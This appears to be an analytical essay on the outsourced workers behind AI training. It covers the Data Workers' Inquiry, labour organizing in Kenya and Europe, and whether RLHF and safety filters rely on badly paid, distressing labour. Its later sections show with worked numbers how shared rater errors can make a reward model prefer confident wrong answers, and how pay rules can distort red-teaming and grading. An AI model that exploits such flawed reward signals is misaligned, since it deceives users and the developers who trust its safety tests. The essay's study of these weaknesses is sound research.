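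Asia's essay gives good evidence that companies pay people in Nairobi to impersonate lovers. He did the work himself, interviewed seven colleagues and reproduced a job advertisement. His evidence linking this work to AI companions is much weaker. He points out that users sometimes asked whether he was real and that the platform recorded everything, but people on an ordinary dating site full of fake profiles would ask the same question, and most platforms keep records. Asia mostly acknowledges that he only suspects this link, although his preface states it as fact. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, dropped some of that caution and simply described the job as "the human labor behind AI sex bots".

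Such accounts cannot show how common a practice is, however many are collected. The 25 workers were not a random sample. They came from ten countries, but not from India or the Philippines, which the Social Science Research Council calls central to this workforce, with millions employed through outsourcing firms. Miceli has sometimes generalized further than this evidence supports. She told Dachwitz that most data workers are paid by the task and have no labor rights, but the moderators in Essen and Nairobi who contributed some of the project's best-known pieces were employees.

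The requirement that recruits already be organizing makes the sample even less representative, because someone who is content with the job is unlikely to become a community researcher. Miceli and colleagues defend the requirement as a safety measure, since experienced organizers have the knowledge and contacts to handle retaliation. This is a good reason, and it would be hard to justify sending an isolated worker to collect testimony against an employer. But readers who knew only the inquiries would probably be surprised by the gains that the randomized trial found for people referred to jobs at Sama.

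The project is also openly political. Its organizers want research to support workers' struggles, and they argue that no choice of method is neutral. Even if they are right, some methods make it easier than others to discover that you were wrong. A survey with a comparison group could find that moderators are no more distressed than other office workers. A set of inquiries by organizers seems unlikely to produce evidence against the view that the industry exploits people. The project's politics don't make Ranta's account of her insurance less credible, but they are a reason to look elsewhere for an overall verdict on the industry.

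One community researcher tested this commitment by supporting neoliberal economic policies and criticizing socialism. Miceli and colleagues report that this made them ask whether they had assumed workers would share their politics, and whether the method should make room for those who don't. They leave the question open. If the project exists so that workers can speak for themselves, it should surely make room for workers who disagree with the team, and the team deserves credit for publishing the example.

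The organizers also helped structure Ranta's zine and brought in a copyeditor, and one of them traveled to Nairobi to help with interviews for a documentary. Miceli writes that every edit she suggested "felt like a small betrayal", because it might make a piece more readable but less true to its author. The team says the method cannot remove this tension but does force researchers to face it. That seems fair about tone, since most authors have editors. For factual claims, editors could do more to distinguish what the worker saw, what colleagues reported and what the worker inferred. This would have helped with Asia's preface, and it need not make anyone's voice less raw.

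Going back over stories of sexual violence retraumatized Ranta, and the team brought in a therapist only afterward. Miceli's main regret is that they did not do so sooner.

### Unions, associations and Data Workers United

Many community researchers held posts in workers' organizations, so it is hard to say how much of the organizing the project caused. For example, Miceli recalls supporting her co-researchers at Telus when they founded the works council there, while the 2025 paper describes them as already organized through a council when they joined the project.

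Organizers also face disagreement among workers about how to classify themselves. Some Kenyan moderators told the team that they were tech workers. German moderators insisted that they were data workers, because their decisions help train AI. Labelers on gig platforms distinguished themselves from moderators, who they believed had better legal protection.

The African Content Moderators Union dates from 2023. Sama had already fired Daniel Motaung after he tried to form a union, and according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inside the hidden battles of Africa's gig workers*, the remaining moderators had to distance themselves from the protesters in writing or risk losing their jobs. In *Data Workers Organizing* (Mathenge, 2024), the documentary made with the team's help, former Sama team leader Richard Mathenge describes how he and his colleagues formed the new union. He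 calls for living wages, transparent pay, training and a role for unions in the industry, but does not report an agreement with any employer.

The president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, Joan Kinyua, and its secretary general, Asia, are both community researchers. Miceli's team helped organize the association's launch. It wants better pay, mental health care and an end to harsh confidentiality agreements. So far it has mostly succeeded in building an organization. In February 2026 it held one of its largest events, a membership drive in a Nairobi park. In October it released guidelines for researchers and journalists, which ISOC LIVE's *Confronting the politics of research and journalism on data work and AI* (2026) describes as a response to recurring harms that data workers had suffered while taking part in their investigations. Miceli spoke at the release of the guidelines, in which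 a workers' association set the terms for addressing much the same complaint that had led her to start the Inquiry.

Workers in Europe have organized more formally. Dachwitz lists works councils in Germany at TikTok and the outsourcing firms Majorel and Telus, as well as the first strikes by content moderators in Spain. The works councils are a gain in themselves, because German law gives them rights to information and a say in some workplace decisions. Dachwitz does not say what the Spanish strikes achieved. Miceli and colleagues write that the Inquiry's findings have informed policymakers, and workers have testified at the European Parliament, but neither the paper nor Miceli's own account mentions a resulting law, pay rise or collective agreement.

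Data Workers United aims to connect these efforts. More than 100 people attended its opening event, held online in late November 2026. DAIR and Superrr back it alongside data workers from countries including Argentina, Brazil, Kenya, the United States and Germany. Its funding comes from the Collaborative for AI in the Public Interest, part of the philanthropic network of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife, Pam. Over the next two years, it plans to build a network that offers workers training, contact with one another and support in labor disputes. It is also considering a global congress for autumn 2027.

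One participant at the opening event asked how to organize where no community of workers exists yet. A colleague from Venezuela advised starting by talking to others and gathering information. An international network could help with this. It could also help when a client moves its contract abroad, which a single works council or national union can do little about. Workers in the two countries could at least compare terms. To stop the client from playing them off against each other, they would also need to refuse the same terms, and Data Workers United will need many more than 100 people for that.

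## Whether RLHF and safety training depend on this labor

Chatbots learn to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests partly from the judgments of paid workers. Critics infer that the workers' conditions are relevant to AI safety. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training a model to be helpful and safe takes many human judgments.
2. Outsourced workers supply these judgments, often on poor terms.
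3. The terms affect the judgments.
4. So a claim that a model is safe is incomplete if it ignores the labor behind it.

One possible conclusion is the moral complaint that companies protect users by exposing workers to the same harm. Another is the technical complaint that badly treated workers produce unreliable data, which makes the model less safe than it appears. The report by the Communications Workers of America and TechEquity makes both complaints and blames workers' lack of control over their tasks for "higher-risk AI systems". The technical complaint needs evidence that working conditions change the labels, but the moral complaint would stand even if every distressed worker labeled perfectly.

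### How human judgments enter training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts with a model that developers have already trained on examples of good answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe the steps that follow. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. The scores have to fit the raters' choices according to this formula:

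P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The formula uses only the gap between the two scores. If A and B have the same score, it gives a 50 percent chance that a rater prefers A. The chance is 73 percent if A scores one point higher and 95 percent if A scores three points higher.

Developers then train the original model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before. The reward model scores these new answers, so raters don't need to see them. A limited number of judgments, including mistaken ones, can therefore affect the model's behavior widely.

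A toxicity filter uses labor differently. Workers read passages and mark the ones that contain, for example, hate speech or sexual abuse. A separate model learns from these labels to recognize such material in unlabeled passages. The developer can use this model to block a chatbot's harmful answers before users see them, or to remove toxic text from the training data for future models.

Companies also pay people to write prompts designed to make a model produce harmful output, which the industry calls red-teaming. Developers use the results to train the model to refuse or to measure how often it fails. Workers suing the data supplier Scale AI said they had to converse with a chatbot about how to poison or murder someone, according to *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a story from the news agency AFP published by Dawn. Scale declined to discuss the lawsuits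 but said it always warns workers about such topics and lets them stop whenever they choose.

### Who did the work

The best-known case is OpenAI's use of Kenyan workers at Sama, a San Francisco-based outsourcing firm that also moderated content for Meta. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), an investigation for TIME, reported that OpenAI began sending Sama tens of thousands of text passages in November 2021. Some described child sexual abuse, murder or torture in graphic detail. Around three dozen workers labeled the passages, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, according to an extract that the Kenyan technology network KICTANet circulated.

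The workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour under contracts worth about $200,000, according to Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think*, which quotes the investigation. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. They had a right to counseling, but they said the sessions didn't help and were rare because of pressure to be productive. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early. Former workers later petitioned Kenya's parliament for stronger protections, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 450*.

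The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI and Sama hired underpaid Workers in Kenya to filter toxic content* reproduces both companies' replies. Sama said that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, and that it asked them to label 70 passages in a nine-hour shift, not up to 250. OpenAI said that it set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. The disputed quota could also affect the quality of the labels, because a worker would have nearly eight minutes per passage to label 70 in a shift, but just over two minutes to label 250.

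OpenAI confirmed that the labels helped build a filter that became part of ChatGPT and helped remove toxic text from training data. The case is therefore strong evidence that a safety feature relied on badly paid and disturbing work. It provides no evidence about the people who ranked ChatGPT's answers for RLHF, although critics often use it to illustrate that process.

Anthropic's early research used crowdworkers for RLHF. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues recruited people through MTurk and the freelance site Upwork. The workers chatted with a model and chose the more helpful of two answers at each turn. In other conversations, they tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful one. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63 percent of the time, compared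 with 50 percent for random guessing. Training on these choices still produced models that crowdworkers preferred.

Both cases predate ChatGPT's release, and it is now much harder to find out who does this work. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, surveyed what five companies had published about six families of models, up to GPT-5 in August 2025. The companies mostly explained how raters compared answers, but said little about how they chose and trained the raters or how the raters' backgrounds might affect the data. Chalkidis found that in recent documents companies had stopped disclosing how they collected human feedback, which might conceal the labor involved.

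The system card that Anthropic published with Claude 4 in May 2025 says that people on data-work platforms help with preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and that Anthropic uses only platforms that share its belief in fair pay. But it does not name the platforms or say how many workers there are, which countries they work in or what they are paid, so outsiders cannot check this commitment.

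More recently, Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, used leaked internal documents to report that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. A company's silence means that the case for the second premise depends heavily on workers and journalists, who are more likely to come forward or investigate when something has gone wrong. The silence itself is not evidence that the company treats workers badly.

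### Do poor conditions produce poor labels?

The most direct evidence comes from the AWU-CWA survey of US data workers. Sixty-nine percent of respondents had to meet an estimated time for each task, and more than half of these thought the time was often too short to do the task accurately. A worker at the outsourcing firm Telus described getting five paid minutes to check a video that could last three hours. Only 14 percent of respondents thought their employer had made the standards for staying in the job completely clear.

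In the survey, 46 percent of respondents said that several times a week or more, they were assigned tasks for which they lacked adequate training. That is a high share, and a better figure than the survey's most striking one, that 87 percent were "regularly" assigned such tasks. The 87 percent appears to count everyone who did not answer "never", including the 37 percent who said it happened "sometimes", meaning at least once a month.

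These are workers' opinions of their own accuracy, and the survey did not check their labels. Time pressure may also lead people to skip tasks instead of doing them badly. More than 60 percent said they had skipped a task or passed it on at least occasionally because they had too little time. The survey gives good reason to suspect that working conditions reduce label quality, but it does not estimate by how much.

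Workers may also produce the answer they think the client wants. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020), based on fieldwork at data-labeling companies in Argentina and Bulgaria, found that clients decided what the images meant and managers passed those decisions down, leaving workers little room for their own interpretation. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labeling, found a similar problem in the Global South, where the threat of not being paid led workers to suppress their own judgment and guess what the requester wanted.

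A client can have good reason to influence the labels. An AI company with a policy on medical advice, for example, wants raters to apply it even if they disagree with it. This becomes a problem when the policy is wrong or unclear and a worker who notices is afraid to say so. Calling the results "human preferences" is also misleading if the raters were mostly following the company's instructions.

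#### Random and shared errors

The harm from bad labels depends on whether the errors are random. Suppose 90 percent of careful raters prefer answer A to answer B. The reward model should then learn a gap of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, between the two scores. If tired raters flip 20 percent of the labels at random, the share of labels favoring A falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74 percent, and the learned gap falls to 1.05.

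A's lead is smaller, but A would stay ahead at any rate of random flipping below 50 percent. More labels would not restore the original 90 percent, but they would make it clearer that A is the better answer. This helps explain how RLHF could work for Anthropic even though its researchers often disagreed with its crowdworkers.

Shared errors can reverse the result. Suppose B is wrong but sounds confident, and raters without time to check the facts choose it in 90 percent of comparisons. If these raters supply 60 percent of the labels and the rest choose A 90 percent of the time, A's share is 42 percent and the reward gap becomes −0.32. The reward model then scores the wrong answer higher, and more labels from the same workforce would not correct the error.

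Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that distress could cause a shared error of this kind. They propose that raters under prolonged strain might come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation, especially when a prompt is about a crisis or loneliness. In one of their illustrations, raters under strain supply 20 percent of the labels and are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to choose the comforting answer. If raters would otherwise be evenly split, this raises the comforting answer's share from 50 to 53 percent and the reward gap by just 0.12.

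Later training can magnify this small shift. Under idealized assumptions, the odds of the model giving the comforting answer instead of the other one rise by a factor of exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. The odds rise by 13 percent if λ is 1 and more than triple if λ is 0.1.

Hiring more people from the same offices would not remove a shared error, and it adds relatively little information. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgments within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The usual quality check, whether raters agree with one another, would miss a shared error. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec point out in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) that people can agree because they have all misunderstood something in the same way.

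But this is a hypothesis with invented numbers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that RLHF raters changed in this way, and most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling. They propose testing whether raters' preference for validating answers grows as they read more disturbing material, but only companies with records of individual raters could run that test. For now, the evidence that short deadlines and unclear instructions affect labels is better than the evidence that trauma does.

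### Has AI feedback replaced the workers?

Developers have replaced much of this labor with AI feedback. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic researchers gave a model a list of principles and had it criticize and rewrite its own answers to harmful prompts. A model then judged which of two answers better followed a principle, and these judgments replaced human labels for harmlessness. People still wrote the principles and many of the harmful prompts, and crowdworkers still supplied preferences about helpfulness. Chalkidis found that companies had since increased their use of model-generated data, including to teach models to reason about safety rules without human-written examples of that reasoning.

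This objection considerably weakens the premise that training takes many human judgments. Needing fewer judgments would also spare some people from reading the worst material, though those who needed the income would benefit less.

It does not show that human judgment has become unnecessary. Cox reported that OpenAI's models still had human readers in September 2026. The same month, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Contractors Hired To Humanise ChatGPT Were Caught Using AI* (2026) described contractors who lost their jobs or projects for using AI tools to review OpenAI-related output. The projects had banned these tools, which suggests that the client wanted something from people that it couldn't get from a model. The firings also show that some supposedly human feedback already comes from AI, and quotas and short deadlines would encourage more of it.

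When there are fewer human judgments, each one can matter more. If developers train an AI judge on flawed human preferences, it may repeat the flaws in every comparison it makes. People increasingly check model-generated labels instead of starting from scratch, and Munir and colleagues found that they tend to confirm plausible ones. Disagreeing takes more effort, and someone with five minutes per task has little time for it.

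### Has the work moved to experts?

The image of a labeler earning $2 an hour may also be out of date. OpenAI said it left Scale AI in 2025 because it needed more specialized data, according to *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025). Scale had started with contractors who labeled text and images, and gradually added better-paid contractors with doctorates or nursing degrees. OpenAI increasingly relied on newer suppliers such as Mercor, which had started out in recruiting. Outlier, a Scale subsidiary, listed work for biologists, Spanish-speaking programmers and Malay speakers at $30 to $50 an hour, according to Dawn. That is at least 15 times what OpenAI's labelers took home at Sama.

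For these workers, the premise about poor terms is much weaker, at least on pay. But the advertised rate leaves out unpaid time. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors, and reports that Outlier mostly did not pay for training and meetings. Someone who earns $40 an hour for 20 hours but spends five more in unpaid training makes $32 an hour. That is still good pay for data work, but the job can be very insecure. One former Outlier worker told the Communications Workers of America about a three-month unpaid suspension, which the worker attributed to an automated flag. The lawsuits against Scale also accuse it of failing to pay people and of wrongly treating employees as contractors.

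Hiring experts improves the labels only if the company uses their expertise. One worker with a PhD said a firm recruited specialists in biology and then gave them the same tasks as everyone else. At Outlier, someone without a business background marked down a business expert's response. The expert said managers preferred that people raise their average by doing more tasks rather than appeal.

Low-paid work also continues. Koebler reported in March 2026 that underpaid Kenyans were still training AI systems and moderating content. AFP reported that Remotasks, another Scale subsidiary, paid about one cent for tasks that could take hours. Scale says its hourly rates equal or exceed the local minimum wage, which is hard to reconcile with AFP's figure. Expert work seems to have grown alongside low-paid work, but the share of each is unclear.

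The shift to experts is also evidence against the claim that AI feedback has made people unnecessary. If a model could supply the same judgments, companies would have little reason to pay a biologist $50 an hour for them.

### Is a safety claim incomplete without the labor?

A developer could answer the technical complaint by arguing that safety can be tested directly. If a model refuses 99 out of 100 dangerous requests in a good test, it doesn't matter whether the people who labeled its training data were tired. This argument is mostly right, because bad labels should lead to bad test results.

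The reply fails when the tests depend on the same kind of labor. If hurried raters reward confident wrong answers during training, and equally hurried raters grade the final model, the model will pass. The AWU-CWA report says Google used to encourage raters to skip specialized answers they lacked the expertise to judge, but in late 2024 began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. Their grades could look the same as a specialist's.

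Payment rules can distort red-teaming too. Another former Outlier worker described having two hours to make a model misbehave, and earning nothing if it didn't. Testers paid this way have an incentive to reuse a trick that works rather than try an unfamiliar attack that might fail. A developer that wants to show that a model is safe should therefore disclose how it paid the testers, how much time the graders had and whether the graders could decline a case. The evidence supports this demand better than the broader ones the critics make.

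Testing cannot resolve the moral complaint that Sama's labelers read descriptions of abuse so that ChatGPT's users would be less likely to see them. If a few dozen people read such material in place of many thousands, the total harm may well fall, and it can be reasonable to ask someone to do a distressing job for the benefit of others. But the employer then owes them decent pay and protection. At $12.50 an hour, OpenAI's $200,000 would have paid for 16,000 hours of labeling. Doubling the workers' take-home pay for those hours, even at the top rate of $2 an hour, would have cost an extra $32,000 before tax.

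A company can truthfully say that its model rarely produces violent text without mentioning the people who labeled violent text. But if it says that it develops AI safely, it should count these workers among the people it keeps safe. Some protections would be fairly simple, such as limiting how long anyone works with disturbing material. In the AWU-CWA survey, 1 percent of workers had such a limit.
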